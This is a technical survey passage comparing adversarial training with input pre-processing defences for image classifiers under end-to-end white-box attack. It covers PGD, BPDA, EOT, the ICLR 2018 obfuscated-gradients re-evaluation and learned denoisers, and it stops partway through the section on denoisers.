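# Adversarial training and input pre-processing defences under end-to-end white-box attack

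## The two defences and the attack that differentiates through both

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "truck" or "frog" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. It usually looks the same as the original to a person. Most defences belong to one of two families, which Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021) compare in *CAP-GAN*. Adversarial training changes the classifier by training it on adversarial examples. Pre-processing leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a component that cleans each picture before classification. Kang and colleagues favoured pre-processing because it takes less computation and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures less. Whether it protects as well as adversarial training depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

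### Budgets and accuracies

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear classifier to explain why a tiny change to an input can matter. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If each of n input numbers shifts by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Because the shifts all push the total in the same direction, and even a small picture holds thousands of numbers, the total can change a lot although no single number changes by more than ε.

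Researchers usually test these defences and attacks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes it a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacks on it require far more computation.

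Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because fooling a model with unlimited changes would prove nothing. This limit is called the perturbation budget, or ε. The most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, limits the change to each pixel value separately. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who run the *RobustBench* leaderboard of defences, use 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Stored colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels. Some papers write this budget as 8, others as 0.031. A second rule, the ℓ2 norm, limits the overall Euclidean length of the change.

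These limits are conventions. Researchers choose them small enough that the true label should stay the same, but a real attacker need not respect them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the limits match real threats poorly. They still consider testing under them useful, because a defence that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

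Every defence then gets two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test pictures that the system classifies correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so the published figure is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

### PGD and its one-step case

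A classifier's loss L measures how wrong its answer is. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. Both use backpropagation to compute the gradient they need.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack of this kind. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses it in the following form.

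1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget, or the valid colour range, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2 until the allotted number of steps is over.

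As a formula, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and Π for the clipping:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

With a budget of eight levels, a colour value of 120 can move anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125, each step is two levels and the gradient stays positive. The first step takes the value to 127. The second takes it to 129, which is clipped to 128, and it stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

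The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the 2014 paper, is the one-step case. It starts at x itself and spends the whole budget at once:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

If the loss were linear in the image, this single step would be the best possible attack. For a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient after each step.

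### The adversarial training objective

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on such pictures. Their loss was an equal mixture of the loss on the clean picture and the loss on its FGSM version, which they regenerated throughout training so that it always targeted the current weights. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a more general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

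Read from the inside out, this formula finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss on each picture most, averages that worst-case loss over the data, and then finds the weights that make the average smallest. If the worst-case loss on a picture is low enough, no permitted change to that picture can fool the classifier.

The inner maximum is hard to find because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and no known method finds the highest one efficiently. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. For CIFAR-10 they ran seven steps of two levels each within a budget of eight, with a new random start each time a picture was reused. To check the approximation, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual pictures and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much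 better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist.

Training then updates the weights as usual, using the attacked pictures. Danskin's theorem justifies this step if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true inner maximum, because the gradient there gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The network has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so neither condition quite holds, and the support for the step is that the worst-case loss fell steadily in training. Seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes per batch to the single one that ordinary training needs.

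### The pre-processor and what the attacker knows

The defended system computes f(g(x)), where x is the input image, g is the pre-processor and f is the classifier. The pre-processor may be a simple operation, such as adding noise or compressing the file, or a purifier, often a generative model trained to turn attacked images into clean-looking ones. In either case, its designer wants g(x) to stay close to x, because f must still recognise the result.

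Adversarial training produces a single network, so an attacker with access to the network also has access to the defence. A pre-processing defence splits the system into a pre-processor and a network, and an attacker may have access to either or both.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Gradient available |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Neither f's weights nor g; at most, the system's answers to submitted pictures | None from the system itself |
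| Grey-box | f and its weights, but not g | That of f alone, at x |
| End-to-end | f, g and all their weights; for a random g, the distribution of its draws | That of the whole pipeline f(g(x)) |

A black-box attacker can still succeed. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on inputs labelled by the target system. They then computed adversarial examples on the substitute and used them against the target, since such examples often carry over from one model to another.

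The names in the table vary between papers. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), call an attacker who is unaware of the defence a "zero-knowledge adversary". The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses "gray box" for someone with limited knowledge of the classifier, such as its training data. It also defines "white box" by knowledge of the classifier and treats knowledge of the added defence separately. So when a paper reports a "white-box" result for a pre-processor, it is worth checking whether the attack differentiated through g or only through f.

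Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, because designs leak and other people can study or reconstruct them. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers and see no justification for studying attackers who do not know about the defence. A defence that resists an informed attacker also resists an uninformed one, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues do allow the defender small secrets that are easy to replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture meet both conditions. A purifier's weights hardly do, since replacing them means training a new network. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) likewise warns that a defence which works only in black-box settings may rest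 on obscurity.

### The gradient of the whole pipeline

An end-to-end attacker runs PGD as before, with the loss of f(g(x)) in place of the loss of f(x). The chain rule gives the gradient. Write z = g(x) for the cleaned picture and change x by a small amount dx. The cleaned picture then changes by

$$dz = J_g(x)\,dx$$

where the Jacobian J_g(x) is the table of g's partial derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output value i changes with input value j. The loss in turn changes by

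$$dL = (\nabla_z L)^{\top} dz = (\nabla_z L)^{\top} J_g(x)\,dx = \left(J_g(x)^{\top}\nabla_z L\right)^{\top} dx$$

The gradient with respect to x is whatever vector multiplies dx in this expression, hence

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker takes the gradient of the classifier f at the cleaned image and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of the pre-processor g. On CIFAR-10 that Jacobian is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, but the attacker doesn't need to construct it, because backpropagating through f and then g computes the product directly. Backpropagation requires g's intermediate values, which can exceed the available memory when g is a long chain of network evaluations. Attackers then use gradient checkpointing, which recomputes the values instead of storing them.

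A two-pixel image shows the effect of the extra factor. Let g be a blur that replaces both pixels with their average, and let the classifier's gradient be (3, −1). The grey-box attacker raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε. This would raise the bare classifier's loss by 4ε, but the blur averages the two changes to zero, so the defence looks perfect. Every entry of the blur's Jacobian is one half, so the end-to-end gradient is (1, 1), and the end-to-end attacker raises both pixels by ε. The blur leaves that change intact, and the loss rises by 2ε. The pre-processor blocks one direction of attack but leaves another open, which the end-to-end attacker finds by differentiating through g.

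### When the gradient is noisy or missing

Many pre-processors are random. They might crop the picture at a random place, or add fresh noise on every run. The gradient then differs from run to run, and an attack that follows a single draw suits a draw that will not come again. The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for another purpose: they wanted printed objects that would fool a classifier from changing viewpoints and in changing light. Applied to a defence, it makes the attacker maximise the average loss over the random draws r. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can estimate it from n independent draws:

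$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(g_{r_i}(x)), y)$$

At every PGD step, the attacker estimates the gradient from n new samples of the defence's randomness. Each step therefore takes n times as much computation as it would with one sample, and halving the noise in the estimate takes about four times as many samples. An evaluation with too few samples can easily make the defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness at one value and attacking the resulting defence. If the attack fails even then, the randomness is probably not what stopped it, and the attack probably needs repair.

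Other pre-processors have no usable gradient at all. Rounding colours to a few levels is a simple case. The output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by zero. For this Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real g on the forward pass, so that the loss is the true loss of the defended system. On the backward pass the attacker puts the derivative of a similar, differentiable function in place of g's. As g(x) is close to x by design, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix:

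$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

This differs from the grey-box gradient only in that the attacker computes the gradient of f at the cleaned picture, which is what the classifier receives, and applies it to the original. The direction is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with the exact gradient would. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or useless. This is unsurprising, because the attacker is then attacking a different system.

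The identity is not always a good enough substitute. In the two-pixel case it would return (3, −1), the direction that the blur cancels. If the defence were that blur followed by rounding, a better substitute would keep the blur and drop only the rounding. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) similarly recommends attacking the full defence or something close to it, and including pre-processing steps wherever possible. For a component that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can average BPDA gradients over many draws.

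### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

EOT and BPDA exist because an attack can fail for two reasons. There may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be one that the gradient does not lead to. The second case is called gradient masking. In the 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues call the gradients obfuscated when the masking follows from the defence's design, and they distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

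Adversarial training can produce masking too, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. If training uses only FGSM, the loss on FGSM pictures can fall because the network has become robust, or because the loss surface has become so sharply curved around each training picture that a single gradient points in a harmless direction. The one-step objective does not favour robustness over this curvature. The curvature is much less likely to defeat multi-step PGD from a random start, which is a large part of the reason to spend the extra computation on it.

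Three checks can reveal gradient masking. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. With no limit on the size of the change, every attack should succeed on every picture, because it can turn the picture into one of something else. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably at fault, and the defence's score is weak evidence of robustness.

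Croce and Hein (2020) built a standard test with such failures in mind. Their *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with a step of twice the budget, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
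- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. When a classifier is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. The DLR loss divides one gap between class scores by another, so inflating all the scores has no effect on it.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes.
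- **Square Attack** is a black-box random search with up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot mislead it.

A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four.

AutoAttack is now the usual test for adversarially trained networks, but it suits pre-processors less well. RobustBench, which relies on AutoAttack, excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop on each input. Many pre-processors fall into at least one of these categories. The reason for the exclusions, according to Croce and colleagues, is that no standard attack is reliable across such defences. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper on adaptive attacks that fitting an attack to a defence cannot be automated.

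### Why every score is an upper bound

A successful attack on a picture proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists, because a longer search, a different loss or a better substitute for g might still have found one. The share of pictures that survive an attack is therefore at least as large as the share that would survive every permitted change, and usually larger. Croce and colleagues note that computing the second share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certified methods prove that no adversarial example exists within some budget, which gives a lower bound on that share, often far below the estimates from attacks.

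Several attacks together give a tighter bound than the best one alone if the evaluator counts a picture as robust only when every attack fails on it. Two attacks that each leave 60% of the pictures correctly classified may together leave as few as 20%, if they succeed on different pictures.

The two families are hard to compare because the weaker defence may score higher if the attack against it was less well fitted. An attacker can usually compute gradients through an adversarially trained network directly. With a pre-processor g, the tightness of the bound on robust accuracy depends on how well the attacker handles g.

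## Nine defences published at ICLR 2018

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues tested how published defences fare against an attacker who handles g properly. They counted 13 papers on defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They set aside two that offered proofs of robustness and one that claimed security only against black-box attackers, and kept the nine that claimed, without proof, to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two proposed adversarial training, and the attacks did not push either below the accuracy it had reported.

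The team attacked each defence under the threat model and on a dataset from its own paper, so that a success would refute the paper's claim. The attacker knew everything about the defence except the individual random draws. Each attack ran until it converged, which took 100 to 10,000 gradient steps. Carlini (2018) adds, in slides for a talk on the work, that the team first reproduced each paper's original result against the weaker attack it had used, and showed the new results to the researchers behind the defence.

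| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie unusually far from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
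| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches neurons off at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generator's closest output | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
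| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples against the current weights | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on one-step examples and on an earlier network's examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The rows can't all be ranked against each other because their datasets, budgets and attack goals differ. Defense-GAN has the highest score, but it was tested on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits that is much easier than CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can't be converted into ℓ∞ budgets. On ImageNet the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman means little. Five rows share a dataset and a budget. Four of these are defences with obfuscated gradients, which score 0% to 9%, and the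 fifth is PGD adversarial training, which scores 47%.

### Shattered gradients

A defence shatters the gradient when it makes the gradient nonexistent or wrong, often through an operation that jumps instead of changing smoothly. In thermometer encoding with ten levels, for example, entry k of the code is 1 if the colour value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 turns another zero into a one. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. Buckman et al. (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known rose from 50.00% to 79.16%. They combined the encoding with adversarial training, using an attack designed for such discrete codes.

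Without adversarial training, the encoding kept 50% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, which replaces the encoding with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. Their substitute was a ramp, in which entry k grows with the colour value once that value passes k/10, instead of jumping to 1. Accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network.

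Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argued in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that a strong defence should be non-differentiable, because an attacker can backpropagate through a differentiable operation such as a median filter. They tested five pre-processors on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. The last two rebuild the picture. Total variance minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and fills in the simplest picture consistent with the rest. Image quilting replaces each small patch with one picked at random from the ten most similar in a database of a million patches of clean photographs. The choice of patch is discrete, so it has no derivative.

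Athalye and colleagues needed only EOT to defeat cropping, BPDA with the identity function for colour reduction and JPEG compression, and both techniques together for the two rebuilding methods. In the original paper, the strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest budget. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to 0%, and the attacker obtained the chosen wrong label every time.

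Calling this the original threat model needs qualifying, because Guo and colleagues had run only grey-box and black-box experiments, in which the attacker did not know about the transformation. They had argued, but not tested, that the defence would remain hard to attack once the attacker did know. The new result refutes that argument but does not contradict the grey-box measurements. Athalye and colleagues also note that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks the exact details of the process, which presumably include the patch database.

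The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, by Ma and colleagues, has a gradient, but that gradient can be misleading. The detector measures how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. The gradient points towards or away from the current neighbours, but other pictures become the nearest ones as the input moves. Ma and colleagues had not intended the method as a defence, and evading it did not require an attack designed for it. Examples that the classifier alone misclassified with high confidence passed the detector as normal 97% of the time, compared with 98% for unmodified pictures.

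### Stochastic gradients

A defence that makes random choices has stochastic gradients, which change with every draw. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299-pixel-wide picture to a random width of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame of zeros 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. They wrote that an attack that considered all of them would be "computationally impossible" and might not even converge. The strongest attack they used instead aimed to defeat 21 fixed patterns at once. In the worst case, it left a standard ImageNet network with 32.8% accuracy on pictures the network had originally classified correctly.

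The attacker does not need all 12,528 patterns, because EOT samples new ones at every step. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack using the 21 fixed patterns overfitted to them and failed on the rest. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Dhillon and colleagues, switches off neurons at random, keeping the more active ones more often. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws of the pruning at each step of their attack and reported 0% accuracy.

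That number came from a weaker version of SAP. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) explains that SAP averages its output over many runs, a step the 2018 re-implementation left out. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without it, the re-implementation had to sample twice as many neurons as the original prescribed, which weakened the defence. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack mostly failed, with a success rate below 50% after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, leaving the random pruning out of the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 0.1%. This confirmed that SAP could be broken, but for two years the evidence had been an attack that did not work against the correct version. The error came to light only because both teams had released their code.

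### Vanishing gradients and reparameterisation

Some pre-processors run a neural network many times in a row, each time on the previous result. An attacker who differentiates through the whole chain multiplies one Jacobian per run, so the gradient exists but can become too small or too large to be useful for an attack. If every Jacobian shrinks the gradient by 1%, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it remains after 3,072 runs, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture. If every Jacobian enlarges it by 1%, it grows about 2 × 10¹³-fold.

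*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) builds on the observation that a generative model trained on clean pictures assigns low probability to adversarial examples. Its purifier goes through the picture value by value, in a chain where each step depends on the earlier ones. At each position, the model estimates the probability of every possible value given the earlier values, and the purifier picks the most probable one within 16 levels of the original. An ordinary classifier behind the purifier kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Song and colleagues also tried an end-to-end attack, but the gradient vanished and the "attacked" pictures came out identical to the originals. Attacking 100 pictures took about ten hours.

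Athalye and colleagues avoided the chain by using BPDA with the identity function, and accuracy fell to 9%. They attacked a close copy of the defence, because they had to use a newer version of the generative model for which trained weights were available. They argue that computing time, such as the ten hours here, should not count in a defence's favour, because taking longer to attack does not make a defence more robust.

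*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses nearly the same idea. A generator G, trained on clean pictures, turns a short list of numbers z into a picture that resembles its training data. To classify x, the defence searches for the z that minimises the squared distance between G(z) and x, running 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starts. The classifier then receives G(z) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues argued that the search itself protects the system because an attacker would have to unroll all its steps. They measured 92% to 99% accuracy on MNIST under white-box attacks, depending on the classifier and the attack.

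This is where reparameterisation, the third attack technique in the 2018 paper, comes in. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the pre-processor leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then the attacker writes the picture as x = h(z) and searches over z instead of over pixels. The defended system becomes

$$f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

and g has dropped out, along with its bad gradient. For a perfect version of Defense-GAN, h is simply the generator. A picture that G has produced is already its own closest match, so the defence would hand it to the classifier untouched. The attacker therefore solves

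$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original. In the second, ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong answer, and c is its weight. Each gradient step passes through the generator once. Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial example for every picture this way. The average change was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would have made the attacker's task only slightly harder.

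Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and often stops at a different z, which moves the prepared picture away from the adversarial point, so these examples failed against the actual system. BPDA succeeded on 45% of the pictures, which is why the table gives 55% and the defence counts as partially broken. The remaining robustness comes from errors in the search rather than from the principle behind the defence, and it is hard to say how much would survive a better-fitted attack.

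### Two kinds of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues had said that some images would have adversarial examples against their PGD-trained network. Athalye and colleagues found such examples, but the network still classified 47% of the test set correctly under their attack, and they saw no sign of obfuscated gradients. They also noted that adversarial training had proved difficult at ImageNet scale, and that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited protection under other distance metrics.

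Cascade adversarial training is meant to give similar protection with less computation. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, first trained one network on one-step adversarial examples. They then attacked this network with several gradient steps per picture and saved the results. A second network, starting from the same initial weights, trained on the saved pictures and on one-step examples generated against itself. An extra loss term pulled the network's internal representation of each attacked picture towards that of the clean one.

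Na and colleagues tested the resulting network with a strong optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner. When the attack could change each colour value by at most four levels, or about 0.015, the network still classified 15 of 100 test pictures correctly. The 15% in the 2018 table appears to come from this test, since Athalye and colleagues report that they could not lower the accuracy the paper claimed. They report accuracy of over 70% for PGD adversarial training under the same limit. The sample of 100 is small, and the two networks differ in more than their training examples, but neither explains a gap of 55 points.

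The likelier explanation is that the saved pictures are adversarial for the first network and never change. The second network can learn to classify them correctly while other adversarial examples remain within the budget. Training searches for those only with a one-step attack, which easily fails when gradients are masked. In the experiments of Na and colleagues, a network trained only on one-step examples classified 95.2% of the pictures correctly after a one-step attack with a budget of 16 levels, but only 92.3% of the clean ones. They traced the higher accuracy under attack to the gradient, which could reverse a short distance along its initial direction. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack at four levels, the same network classified 4% correctly.

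Song and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with two forms of adversarial training. At 8/255, the network trained on FGSM examples kept 91% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under the strongest attack they tried. The network trained on multi-step examples kept 32% accuracy under its strongest attack.

The pre-processing papers had compared their defences with adversarial training on one-step examples. Samangouei and colleagues used training on FGSM examples as a baseline for Defense-GAN, and it kept between 1% and 28% accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Guo and colleagues chose ensemble adversarial training, which takes its one-step examples from several networks. It scored 1.84% under DeepFool, an iterative attack that seeks the smallest sufficient change, while three of their transformations scored between 35% and 45%.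 They acknowledged that their own attacker, unlike the one facing the adversarially trained network, did not know part of the defence. They also considered it a disadvantage that adversarial training produces a differentiable network, which is therefore open to attack. But differentiability also made the reported accuracy of adversarial training believable, because researchers could attack the network properly before publishing.

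### Transformations added to adversarial training

Several of the nine papers proposed combining a transformation with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues report results for two such combinations. The accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. They explain that the network had been trained against a weaker attack designed for discrete codes, and so never on examples as strong as those BPDA finds. Adding the encoding therefore made the defence worse by weakening the training examples.

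Song and colleagues claimed about 70% accuracy under a perturbation of 8/255 for PixelDefend combined with a classifier trained on FGSM examples. Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of a network trained with PGD and found no gain over that network alone.

Random resizing looked most promising when combined with adversarial training. Xie and colleagues entered this combination in a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that it scored 0.924, against 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone, and took second place in the defence track. But the contest tested every defence on the same images, produced by the 156 competing attacks, so the score does not reflect an attack fitted to this defence. The 2018 paper gives no figure for the combination under such an attack. Guo and colleagues left combining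 their own defence with adversarial training to future work. Only two combinations were therefore tested end to end, and neither beat adversarial training alone.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns in a paper's results that suggest masked gradients. Each pattern shows that an attack missed adversarial examples it should have found, but not why, since a badly tuned attack can produce the same pattern as a masked gradient. Results from the nine papers and their re-evaluations illustrate most of the five patterns.

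1. *One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.* In the strongest test by Xie and colleagues, a standard network kept 32.8% under FGSM and 62.9% under the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack. But that attack looks for the smallest change that works and stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight resizing can undo it, while FGSM spends its whole budget. The two attacks did not make changes of the same size.

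2. *Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.* Examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced thermometer encoding to 67%, when the white-box attack had left 80%. For SAP, Dhillon and Carlini found that examples from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which gave them the idea for the attack that worked. A white-box attack can also lose such a comparison because it ran for too few steps.

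3. *Attacks without a limit on the change fall short of 100% success.* The Carlini–Wagner attack on Defense-GAN had no such limit, yet it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time. Samangouei and colleagues had run it for 100 steps with fixed settings, so the search may simply have stopped too early.

4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not.* If 100,000 random points within the budget include a misclassified one, a gradient attack should have found it too. With a randomised defence, though, the classifier makes occasional mistakes on any picture, and 100,000 tries will turn some of them up by luck.

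5. *A larger budget does not raise the success rate.* With PixelDefend in front of an ordinary network, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 78% at budgets of 2, 8 and 16 levels alike. Here too the attack was looking for the smallest change, and it may have left the additional budget unused.

Athalye and colleagues also allow that gradients may be masked when none of the five signs is present. Of the nine papers, they single out the one by Mądry and colleagues as having run all of these tests before publication.

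## Learned denoisers and adversarial training compared on CIFAR-10

Most of the pre-processors from the ICLR 2018 papers scored well because their gradients were missing, random or vanishing. A learned denoiser, by contrast, is an ordinary neural network that takes an attacked picture and returns a cleaned one in a single pass, so an attacker can backpropagate through it as easily as through the classifier behind it. The same PGD attack works on a denoiser and on an adversarially trained network, without BPDA or EOT, which makes their scores easier to compare. Kang and colleagues ran this comparison on CIFAR-10 in 2021 with three denoisers: APE-GAN, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) and their own CAP-GAN.

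### What the denoisers learn to match

All three denoisers are trained on pairs of a clean image x and its attacked version x_adv, while the classifier f stays fixed. They differ in their training objective. Pixel-level consistency means the denoised image g(x_adv) looks like the original, g(x_adv) ≈ x. Feature-level consistency means the classifier responds similarly to both, f(g(x_adv)) ≈ f(x), where f(x) denotes either the class scores or the activations of a late layer.

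Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, trained a denoiser at the pixel level using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator cleans attacked pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish its output from real clean pictures. The generator's loss is 0.7 times the mean squared pixel error plus 0.3 times a penalty that falls as the discriminator becomes more likely to classify the output as clean. The attacked training pictures were made with FGSM, using a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, or about 25 levels. In the paper's own tests, APE-GAN raised accuracy from 22.2% to 73.6% under FGSM and from 0% to 69.5% under the ℓ2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, while reducing clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

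HGD followed an unsuccessful attempt to defend a classifier by removing noise at the pixel level. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a denoiser on ImageNet to minimise pixel error. They used a U-net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size. At a budget of 16 levels, the denoiser reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it.

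To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the denoised picture x̂ shifts the activations of each layer l of the classifier:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

The little noise that the denoiser had left grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network, the shift was close to the one that the attacked picture caused without denoising. They called this error amplification, and responded by moving the loss to the top of the classifier:

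$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

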